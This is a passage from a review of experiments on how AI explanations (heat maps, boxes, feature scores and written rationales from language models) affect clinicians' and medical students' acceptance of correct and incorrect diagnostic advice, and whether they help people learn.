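With the standard model, heat maps added only 1.5 points. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* found a larger gain in its own experiment, and suggests that the gain was smaller here because the clinicians had also seen biased explanations, which may have reduced their trust. If so, heat maps add less to correct advice when a model is often wrong, and the break-even formula is too optimistic about weak models. For example, if G fell to 1.5 and L stayed at 6.9, the break-even accuracy would rise from 42% to 82%. But L may change too, since these clinicians did no worse with heat maps when the advice was biased.

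### Two mammography experiments with different results

Two further experiments tested whether heat maps help radiologists resist smaller errors in AI advice on mammograms. In both, radiologists used categories based on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which a higher category generally means greater suspicion of cancer.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists from Europe and Iran rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, producing 2,760 decisions. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a real AI, but the researchers had written them. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

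The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their average errors also tended to match the AI's in size and direction. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell from the 50-point drop exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did, but they evidently influenced the radiologists strongly.

Explanations made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. One group saw only the AI's suggestions, another could also open a heat map, and a third had both a heat map and a chart of how features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly affected the suggestion. The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the suggestion, but they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

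This is weaker evidence against heat maps than one would expect from 2,760 decisions. The researchers divided the radiologists into seven groups and used four of them to test whether videos about the strengths and weaknesses of AI affected their decisions. If the groups were about equal in size, only around 40 radiologists took part in the comparison of explanations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

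The heat maps were also of limited use for exposing the errors. A senior radiologist had drawn them by hand to mark the area most likely to be diseased. Even a map that marks the right spot can't show that the AI has rated that spot one category too high or too low.

A more recent experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, found a large benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps. Without telling them, the researchers had moved 30% of the recommendations by one category.

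For half of the altered recommendations, the radiologists saw the AI's advice before making a decision. For the other half, they read the mammogram first, then saw the advice and could revise their judgement. The table shows how often the wrong advice misled them.

| When the radiologists saw the wrong advice | AI only | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
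| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heat maps roughly halved the number of errors. When the advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations without heat maps and 20.0% with them, the largest improvement of any experience level. This is encouraging for trainees, although two people can't represent them all. Experience protected radiologists only partly, since the two most experienced still followed 30.0% of the wrong recommendations when the advice came first without a heat map.

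The design may have exaggerated the benefit of the heat maps. The radiologists saw them last, after reading every mammogram twice and working with the faulty AI once, and that experience alone may have made them more sceptical. The effect was also smaller after statistical adjustment. The adjusted odds ratios were 0.56 when the advice came first and 0.61 when it came second, compared with about 0.38 and 0.41 from the raw counts.

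How the researchers created the errors could matter even more. They altered the recommendations of a working model. If the heat maps still reflected the model's original answers, some would have contradicted the altered advice, for example by strongly highlighting a mass labelled harmless. A radiologist could use that contradiction to spot the error. When the model itself misclassifies a mass, such a contradiction is less likely, because the same faulty calculation produces both the answer and the heat map.

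### Boxes, example images and named features

Other explanations show where a finding is, or what similar cases look like. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study by Prinster and colleagues that compared these two kinds in 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The physicians looked at each of eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong in a quarter of the cases. The advice came with either a box around the suspected abnormality or similar images from earlier cases.

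When the advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example images, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. Even if boxes did lower accuracy by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong, they would still give higher overall accuracy with any model that is right more than 25% of the time. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

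The boxes also led physicians to accept the advice faster, even when it was wrong. A trainee who spends less time on an image has less opportunity to notice a mistake or learn from it, although speed is useful in a busy clinic. Physicians with less task expertise also saw less difference in usefulness between correct and incorrect advice than experts did, so they may be less likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

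Example images can also accompany named features, which are closer to how radiologists explain a diagnosis to each other. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* with six radiologists at Ulm University Hospital. The radiologists judged how likely each of 36 lung nodules was to be malignant. Each nodule came with a model's rating, and the researchers chose the cases so that half the ratings were wrong.

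For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the rating. For another 12, they also saw scores for features such as roundness, texture and how spiky the edge was. For the last 12, they saw these scores and a typical image for each feature.

The radiologists were most accurate with the fullest explanation when the model was right, and least accurate with it when the model was wrong. In the wrong cases, scores alone made little difference, but the radiologists' confidence in the model's ratings tended to rise as the explanations became more detailed. Critics of explanations fear this pattern, and here, unlike in the mammography experiments, both the errors and the explanations came from the model itself.

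The evidence is limited, however. Each version included only six wrong ratings, so the six radiologists made 36 decisions on wrong ratings for each version. Each version also used different nodules, and accuracy could have been lower with the last one because the nodules the model got wrong were harder. The radiologists saw a single flat image of each nodule and no patient history, which may have made them rely on the model more than usual.

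If the effect is real, it may have arisen because the explanations were mostly correct. The model recognises the features with an average accuracy of 92%, so it may often have described a nodule correctly but given the wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?*, people were also more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a correct explanation. A trainee could check the edge and texture, find that the model had described both correctly, and learn the wrong link between those features and cancer.

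The same explanations might also teach something useful. The radiologists in Ulm valued them as reminders of the criteria for malignancy, and one said that the example images could draw attention to parts of a nodule that a radiologist had missed at first glance. Researchers would have to test radiologists on new nodules without the model to find out whether such reminders improve later diagnoses or whether radiologists instead remember the model's wrong conclusions.

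### When a picture can expose an error

The table shows how adding a visual explanation affected the share of correct decisions when the AI was wrong. It leaves out Prinster and colleagues' experiment because every participant in that experiment saw an explanation.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lung lesions, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* | The model's own | −6.9 points (could be zero) |
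| Circuit boards, same publication | The model's own | +10.5 points |
| Lung nodules, Gallée and colleagues | The model's own | Worse with scores and example images |
| Respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues | A model trained to be biased | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| Mammograms, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Written by the researchers | No significant difference |
| Mammograms in Milan, AuntMinnieEurope | Altered by the researchers | +17 to +18 points |

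Heat maps gave clear protection against wrong advice only in Milan, where they may have contradicted the altered advice, and in the circuit board factory, where the errors were real. The factory workers had an advantage over the radiologists because they knew what a faultless board looked like. When a heat map highlighted a component, they could see whether it was missing or in the wrong place. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow on an X-ray still has to do the hard part of the task, which is deciding whether the shadow is a lesion.

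Visual explanations therefore seem to protect people best when checking the highlighted area is easier than solving the whole problem. This would also fit the brain tumour experiment, where the confidence map could mark part of the model's answer as doubtful. A heat map doesn't show which parts of an answer are probably wrong.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports similar evidence from interviews with radiologists. To stage a lung cancer, a radiologist finds the individual lesions and then uses them to determine an overall stage. One kind of explanation let the radiologists check whether the model had got individual lesions right. But it didn't let them check how the model had arrived at the stage, so they could miss an error in that step.

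Cancers that the AI misses are a harder problem, because boxes and outlines mark only what a model has found. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment with people reading mammograms. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A trainee who barely looks at a cancer is unlikely to learn from the mistake unless somebody points it out later.

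*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammogram readers in Britain's National Health Service, recommends calibrating the software's thresholds with this danger in mind. A lower threshold would make the AI flag more areas, so it would miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. Readers would lose time on the false alarms, but each one at least marks an area they can check.

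## Written explanations from language models

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale is an argument for the model's answer, and it mostly includes supporting evidence. Readers could spot errors more easily from written claims than from a heat map's colours, but only if they know enough to check the claims and take the time to do so.

A language model's explanation can sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, partly because of how it is produced. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model diagnosed photographs of skin and a language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for each diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. When the first model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, a recognised warning sign. GPT-4V rarely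 invented signs, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

In *Fool Me Once?*, three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, and explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less. The facts in an explanation may therefore help a knowledgeable reader spot wrong advice, even if the style doesn't.

### Chest radiology with a strong and a weak language model

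AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment from Seoul National University Hospital that was published in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. They worked first unaided, then with a suggested diagnosis and written rationale from one of two set-ups.

In the strong set-up, GPT-5 received patient information and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the weak set-up, the older GPT-4o received the same patient information and the images themselves, and was right in 27%. Because both the model and the input changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap in accuracy.

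The researchers also scored the quality of the rationales. When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but also more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise have accepted 40% of the wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that share to 53%.

For example, one patient had a rare tumour of the lining of the lung, but the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers accepted that diagnosis. Another patient had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, which three of five readers had missed on their own. The model suggested it with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers then chose it.

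The rationales may not fully explain why readers accepted the errors, because the researchers did not assign strong and weak rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for, and readers might have accepted it without any rationale. Comparing responses to the same wrong diagnosis with a strong rationale, a weak one and none would show how much the rationale matters.

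Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which in the same example would lower the share accepted from 40% to 26%. Readers who were confident in their own diagnosis were also somewhat less likely to accept them (odds ratio 0.80). But there were only ten readers, so a few of them could account for much of the difference between experts and others. The cases also came from a Korean teaching website, and RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* points out that such cases tend to be harder and more unusual than everyday ones.

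### Short answers, ranked lists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compared different ways of writing the explanation. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses as free text.

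One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table cover both advice with correct explanations and advice with incorrect ones.

| Format | Accuracy of the AI | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
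|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer (last column), which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. They also followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning and 91% of those that came with sound reasoning. If they had been checking the steps, they should have followed a smaller share of the diagnoses with faulty reasoning.

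Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 solved one more of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave a short answer, and that case alone could have raised the radiologists' scores by as much as 5 points. The reasoning group led the short-answer group by only 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

The researchers tried two ways of separating the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant benefit (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, it had no significant benefit. The radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

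The ranked list, which resembles the way doctors reason, had the most worrying result. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, most radiologists still chose it, although the correct one was lower on the list in three of the seven cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. That could explain why doctors miss a diagnosis that is not on the list, but not why they choose a wrong one when the correct one is listed. The three formats were wrong on partly different cases, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

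### Text with and without a heat map

*Fool Me Once?* compared written explanations directly with heat maps. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students, and the researchers mainly sought people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI. The advice came with no explanation for 20 of them, a heat map for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20. It was right 70% of the time.

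When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were most vulnerable to wrong advice when it came with a largely accurate description of the X-ray. They were 10.1% more likely to agree with that advice than with advice that had no explanation.

Adding a heat map probably helped because it gave participants a second piece of evidence that could contradict the text. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. Participants given only text seemed unable to treat a bad explanation as a warning, as they could with heat maps, and they tended to agree with the AI even when much of the text was wrong.

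The four versions did not differ significantly over all 80 X-rays, because the extra agreement with the AI hurt participants when it was wrong but helped them when it was right. Participants still ranked text alone best on average and heat maps alone worst. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that let its staff choose would therefore risk ending up with text alone, which protected participants least against wrong advice.

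### Students who gave up the right answer

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what a written explanation adds to AI advice. In Wuhan, 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year chose medication for 15 patients from five options. They divided 100 points among the options according to how likely they thought each was to be right, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice was right 73% of the time, and about half the students saw it with an explanation.

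When the advice was right, students who saw explanations gave the correct drug an average of 93.7 points, compared with 87.4 for students who did not, a gain of 6.3. When the advice was wrong, students who saw explanations gave the correct drug 9.4 points, compared with 14.3 for the others, a loss of 4.9. By the break-even formula used for heat maps, these explanations would do more harm than good only if the model were right less than about 44% of the time.

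Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the advice = odds before × weight of the advice × persuasiveness of the explanation

If an AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread equally across the other four options, the weight of its advice is 0.73 ÷ (0.27 ÷ 4), or about 10.8. The last factor is 1 without an explanation and exp(λq) with one, where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily such explanations sway the person.

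Suppose a student divides 100 points among several drugs, giving the correct one 60 and a wrong one 10, and the AI recommends that wrong one. Because the AI is usually right, the odds on the wrong drug should rise from 1:9 to about 1.2:1, so even a perfectly rational student would now give it 55 points and the correct drug 30. If an explanation then doubles the odds, the wrong drug gets 71 points and the correct one only 20. That extra shift is unjustified if explanations sound just as good when the AI is wrong.

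After wrong advice, students whose first choice was correct put 35.7 points on the correct drug if the advice had no explanation and 21.3 if it had one, so the explanation lowered their result by 14.4 points. Explanations helped students whose first choice was wrong by almost as much when the advice was right, raising the points they put on the correct drug by 13.8, from 74.6 to 88.4.

One of the paper's main claims is that students who saw explanations overestimated the AI's accuracy by 15 points. That figure is for correct advice, where students without explanations already overestimated it by 11 points, so the explanations added only about 4. With or without explanations, students trusted wrong advice less than correct advice, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

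Half the students saw the AI's top two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that this made explanations more harmful, because explaining wrong advice lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points and the others' by 3.1. But the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and explanations also gave the correct drug more points than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6 against 7.3). The probabilities seem to have protected students a little, and the explanations seem to have removed part of that protection. When the AI was right, accuracy was lower with the probabilities (91.7 against 95.6).

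### Why correct explanations helped in some experiments and not in others

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered medical students' diagnostic accuracy and that correct ones brought no significant benefit. The 111 students had finished their basic courses but had not begun their main hospital rotations. They answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, correct explanations or misleading ones, according to *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026). The researchers wrote the misleading explanations to be plausible, often with accurate premises that led to a wrong conclusion.

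Students without explanations got 21% of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing among five options. Those with correct explanations got 23%, and those with misleading ones got 9%.

Correct explanations helped surprisingly little, given that students who are close to guessing have the most to gain from being told the answer. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, so students chose that option on about 64% of all questions. If the correct explanations had pointed to an answer just as clearly, students should have followed them about as often and scored around 60%. The correct explanations were probably less direct or harder to understand, so the experiment doesn't show that students generally resist good reasons and accept bad ones.

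Other groups did benefit from correct text. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and gave them AI advice that was right in 10 of 12 cases. Some saw only the model's prediction and confidence, and others also saw a rationale from GPT-4V. The table compares the effects of adding text in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | AI right | AI wrong |
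|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Senior medical students | Advice with and without text | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Advice with and without text | +4.8 points | −6.5 points |
| Teng and colleagues | Junior medical students | Text and no AI at all | +2 points (not significant) | −12 points |

Khanna's students and the lay participants could always see which answer the AI recommended, and the text made them more likely to choose it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial using a realistic task, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one, and also did better than the model alone. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether the model's answers or its reasons made the difference.

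Written explanations also raised students' confidence. On a three-point scale, Teng's students rated their confidence at 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Those who read misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Misleading explanations made students less accurate but more confident, which is the worst result under Hunt's measure. In the brain tumour experiment, by contrast, the weak model without explanations made physicians less confident. If any of these effects last, written explanations could produce a more dangerous kind of false learning than a wrong outline shown without one.

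### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases from photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, but lowered lay participants' accuracy by 15 to 21 points. Xu argues in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for others it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

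This account is plausible, but the physicians' scores are weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. Bad advice could have swayed many of them without lowering their scores, because most of the diagnoses it replaced would already have been wrong. Counting how often they replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would be more informative.

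To compare people on the same task, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students. They labelled participants "deferential" if those participants got cases right only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were 6.7 percentage points more common among the students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But the label also fits someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then made a different mistake. It therefore measures knowledge as well as deference, which is consistent with deferential participants also doing worse without AI.

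Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written rationale, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 better). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, nonetheless reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction and no explanation. The rationales may have helped in one respect, because physicians who saw them were better at judging when they were right.

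Other experiments show that wrong AI suggestions can mislead qualified doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases with optional access to ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice, since no group worked without AI. Even so, medical training and a course on AI did not fully protect these physicians, and long experience did not stop the American radiologists from choosing the wrong diagnosis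 at the top of a ranked list.

In Khanna's results, knowledge protected students from wrong advice, but explanations of that advice removed part of the protection. After reading such an explanation, students who had started with the right answer still gave the correct drug 21.3 points, while students who had started with a wrong answer gave it 3.6. The explanations lowered scores most among students who had started with the right answer, but those students also had the most points to lose.

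How sure people are of their own answers also seems to matter. Khanna and colleagues found a particularly large loss, 12.4 points, among able students who were appropriately unsure of their answers. In Seoul, readers who were confident in their own diagnosis accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A trainee often has the right idea but doubts it, and a fluent argument for another answer can then change their mind. This could be how false learning from text begins, although a trainee who reads the correct answer afterwards might instead remember the case as a lesson about trusting AI.

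Keeping novices away from language models would also exclude the people who may benefit most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports an experiment led by Severin Schramm at the Technical University of Munich, in which readers of brain MRIs described what they saw to a language model. The least experienced readers gained the most, but the model was more accurate when given experienced readers' descriptions. The same model can therefore be weaker for a novice than for an expert, because the novice gives it worse information.

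### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of Xu's participants judged each image before they saw the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice from the start. The share of deferential participants was generally higher when the advice came first. Among physicians with written rationales, it was 19 percentage points higher, the largest increase for any kind of explanation. However, the 153 physicians were split into eight groups, so this difference amounts to about four people.

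The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The Seoul result adds some support for this advice, since doctors who are already confident in their opinion may be harder to talk out of it. But many of the students in Khanna's study gave up correct answers even though they had also answered first, so answering first is not much of a safeguard on its own.

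### Which models are weak now

As of late 2026, newer models have overtaken GPT-4V, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the model in *Fool Me Once?* was a small one that the researchers had trained on X-ray reports. The error rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often the best current systems would be wrong.

Clinicians can still encounter weak models. A hospital may keep an old tool for years because replacing it takes money and a new round of approval. A good model can also perform poorly on types of patients, scanners or diseases missing from its training data, even though its text may be just as fluent.

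As models improve, their remaining errors may also become harder to catch. Khanna and colleagues expect better models to write more persuasive explanations of both right and wrong answers, and the Seoul readers accepted more wrong suggestions when the rationale was better. A model that errs once in fifty cases will mislead doctors far less often than one that errs once in four, but doctors will also get little practice in spotting its mistakes and have little reason to expect them.

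### No unaided test on new cases

None of these experiments tested people on new cases after removing the AI. In the Seoul experiment, the unaided readings came before the AI-assisted ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues measured performance at a single point in time and call for longer studies. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* had AI advice for every X-ray.

Xu's experiment came closest to measuring learning. Participants who first saw an image with the AI's advice then saw it again without the advice and could change their answer. But they could remember what they had seen moments earlier, as could the physicians who outlined the same scan twice in the brain tumour experiment.

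Khanna's data would allow a rough test of learning. Each student answered 15 cases in a row, giving an unaided first answer to each before seeing the AI's advice. If explanations taught students anything, true or false, the first answers of students who saw them should have gradually diverged from those of students who didn't. But the effect would probably be hard to detect, because the cases were drawn at random from 817 questions. A student who learned a wrong reason for choosing a drug might never have seen another case where it applied.

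## Experiments on designs that make people learn

Some experiments on everyday decisions, such as choosing a meal or an exercise, compared ways of presenting an AI's help. Unlike the experiments on written explanations, they tested people on new cases after removing the AI. Most participants were members of the public, and the final test usually came within minutes. The results can show which designs are worth trying with clinicians, but a design that helps people learn to choose meals may fail in radiology.

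### Withholding the answer

People who already have the AI's answer have little reason to think about the explanation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more when they have to work out the answer themselves. In three experiments, participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. The 24 questions covered eight facts, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each fact, participants answered one question unaided, then one with help, then one unaided to test whether they could apply the fact to new meals.

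For some facts, the help came from a simulated AI that was always right. For others, participants had no AI but found out after answering whether they were right, either with or without a short explanation. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (score afterwards − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone who rises from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement, so their result is 0.5. If someone's percentage falls, the researchers divide the change by the earlier percentage instead of by the possible improvement.

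| Experiment | What the AI showed | Learning with AI | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (251 people) | Answer and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Second (268 people) | Answer and explanation, after the person's own answer | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Third (221 people) | Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

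All three designs improved decisions while people had the AI's help. But people learned no more from seeing the AI's answer with an explanation than from being told only "correct" or "not quite", even when they had answered first. They learned significantly more from the explanation alone (p = 0.0007), about as much as from feedback with an explanation. A replication of the third experiment produced the same pattern. The paper gives the replication's sample size as both 270 and 300, but the breakdown by gender adds up to 300.

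The second experiment weakens the case for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining the explanation with what they already knew.

No single experiment compared showing the explanation alone with showing the answer and explanation together. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but the replication used only volunteers, so this difference is unlikely to account for the result. The screen layout might account for it. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the answer in the other two, so the arrows may have drawn more attention to the explanation when it appeared alone.

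The AI in these experiments never made a mistake, so the experiments can't show how a weak model would affect learning. Someone who has to work out the answer from an explanation may notice when the explanation makes no sense. But the same effort could also make a false explanation easier to remember, especially for a novice who can't check it.

The design would also suit some radiology tasks better than others. Software could point out that a lung nodule has a spiky edge and leave the radiologist to judge whether it is cancer. It is harder to explain a tumour outline without revealing it, because a confidence map already shows roughly where the outline should go.

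People who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.388 versus 0.255). Doctors may enjoy such work more than most people, but a tired trainee at the end of a shift may not put in the effort.

### Answering the user's likely mistake

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer without addressing the answer the user had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that compare the two answers. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, was 62 and inactive, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would pick resistance training for her, but the AI suggested Pilates.

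The ordinary explanation lists all the reasons Pilates suits Natalie, including its low to moderate intensity and that she can do it indoors in a group. The contrasting explanation compares Pilates with resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

To predict the likely mistake, the researchers trained a model on laypeople's unaided choices. A second model, trained on an exercise expert's choices, supplied the weight of each feature, such as intensity or flexibility. The program then compared the two exercises feature by feature:

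advantage of the AI's choice = weight of the feature × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely mistake)

Features on which the exercises do not differ drop out, and a language model turns the rest into a few sentences.

The 628 participants answered five questions unaided, then 14 with their group's version of the AI, then five more unaided. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table shows the final unaided scores, adjusted for scores on the first five questions, and how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

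| Version | Unaided score afterwards | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown afterwards | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from the contrast with the likely mistake than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). The difference of 8 points is less than half a question on a five-question test. The contrast with the likely mistake also seemed to work better than the contrast with a random alternative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

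The comparison with the group without AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise. If they did not apply the same criteria to the group without AI, the AI groups may look better than they should.

The contrast had no effect on over-reliance. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants in the AI groups got 14% of the questions right, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without AI. For the wrong advice, the researchers chose the mistake people were most likely to make, and the contrast compared it with an even worse choice, so even a careful reader of the explanation would have ended up with a wrong answer. The same could happen in radiology if a model contrasts two diagnoses and the patient has neither.

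A design can therefore help people learn without making them better at rejecting bad advice. The average unaided score could also hide false learning, because people may have learned from the ten correct answers while the four wrong ones strengthened a misconception.

Participants' sense of competence did not correlate with how much they learned, and those who learned more enjoyed the task slightly less. People who saw the contrast after giving their own answer felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw it beforehand, so clinicians might dislike software that criticises their decisions.

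### Teaching with explained examples

Software can also use explanations purely for teaching, on cases where the correct answer is known. In *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024) taught 249 people without medical training to recognise breast cancer on mammograms. In each of ten rounds, participants saw one image with cancer and one without, both correctly labelled, and then classified four new images unaided. About half of the participants also saw Grad-CAM heat maps on the labelled examples.

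In the last round, people who had seen heat maps classified 84.65% of the images correctly, compared with 82.37% for the others. That is about one more correct image for every 11 people. Over all ten rounds, the advantage narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077), but the researchers treat it as confirming their hypothesis.

Both groups improved significantly from their first test, so most of the improvement evidently came from the labelled examples. The heat maps may have helped some people more than others. Participants who said they did not think in pictures improved by 19 points with heat maps and by 12 without, but the evidence for this difference is also weak.

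Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues tested heat maps under very favourable conditions. They used only images that the model had classified correctly and heat maps that matched the areas experts had marked, and they left out borderline cases. The heat maps pointed to the lesion, as a teacher would, which a weak model's heat maps often would not do.

In a larger experiment under less favourable conditions, people learned nothing measurable. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Participants classified ten photographs unaided, ten with AI and ten more unaided. One group saw only the model's prediction, and another saw the prediction and the model's confidence. Four other groups also saw an explanation, either similar photographs or image patches that represented features the model had or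 had not used.

In every group, accuracy rose with the AI on and then returned to about its starting level. The study had no group without AI, so tiredness could have hidden a small gain. Participants earned only six US cents per set of tasks, which may not have encouraged much effort. Still, 200 people per group should have been enough to reveal a large lasting benefit.

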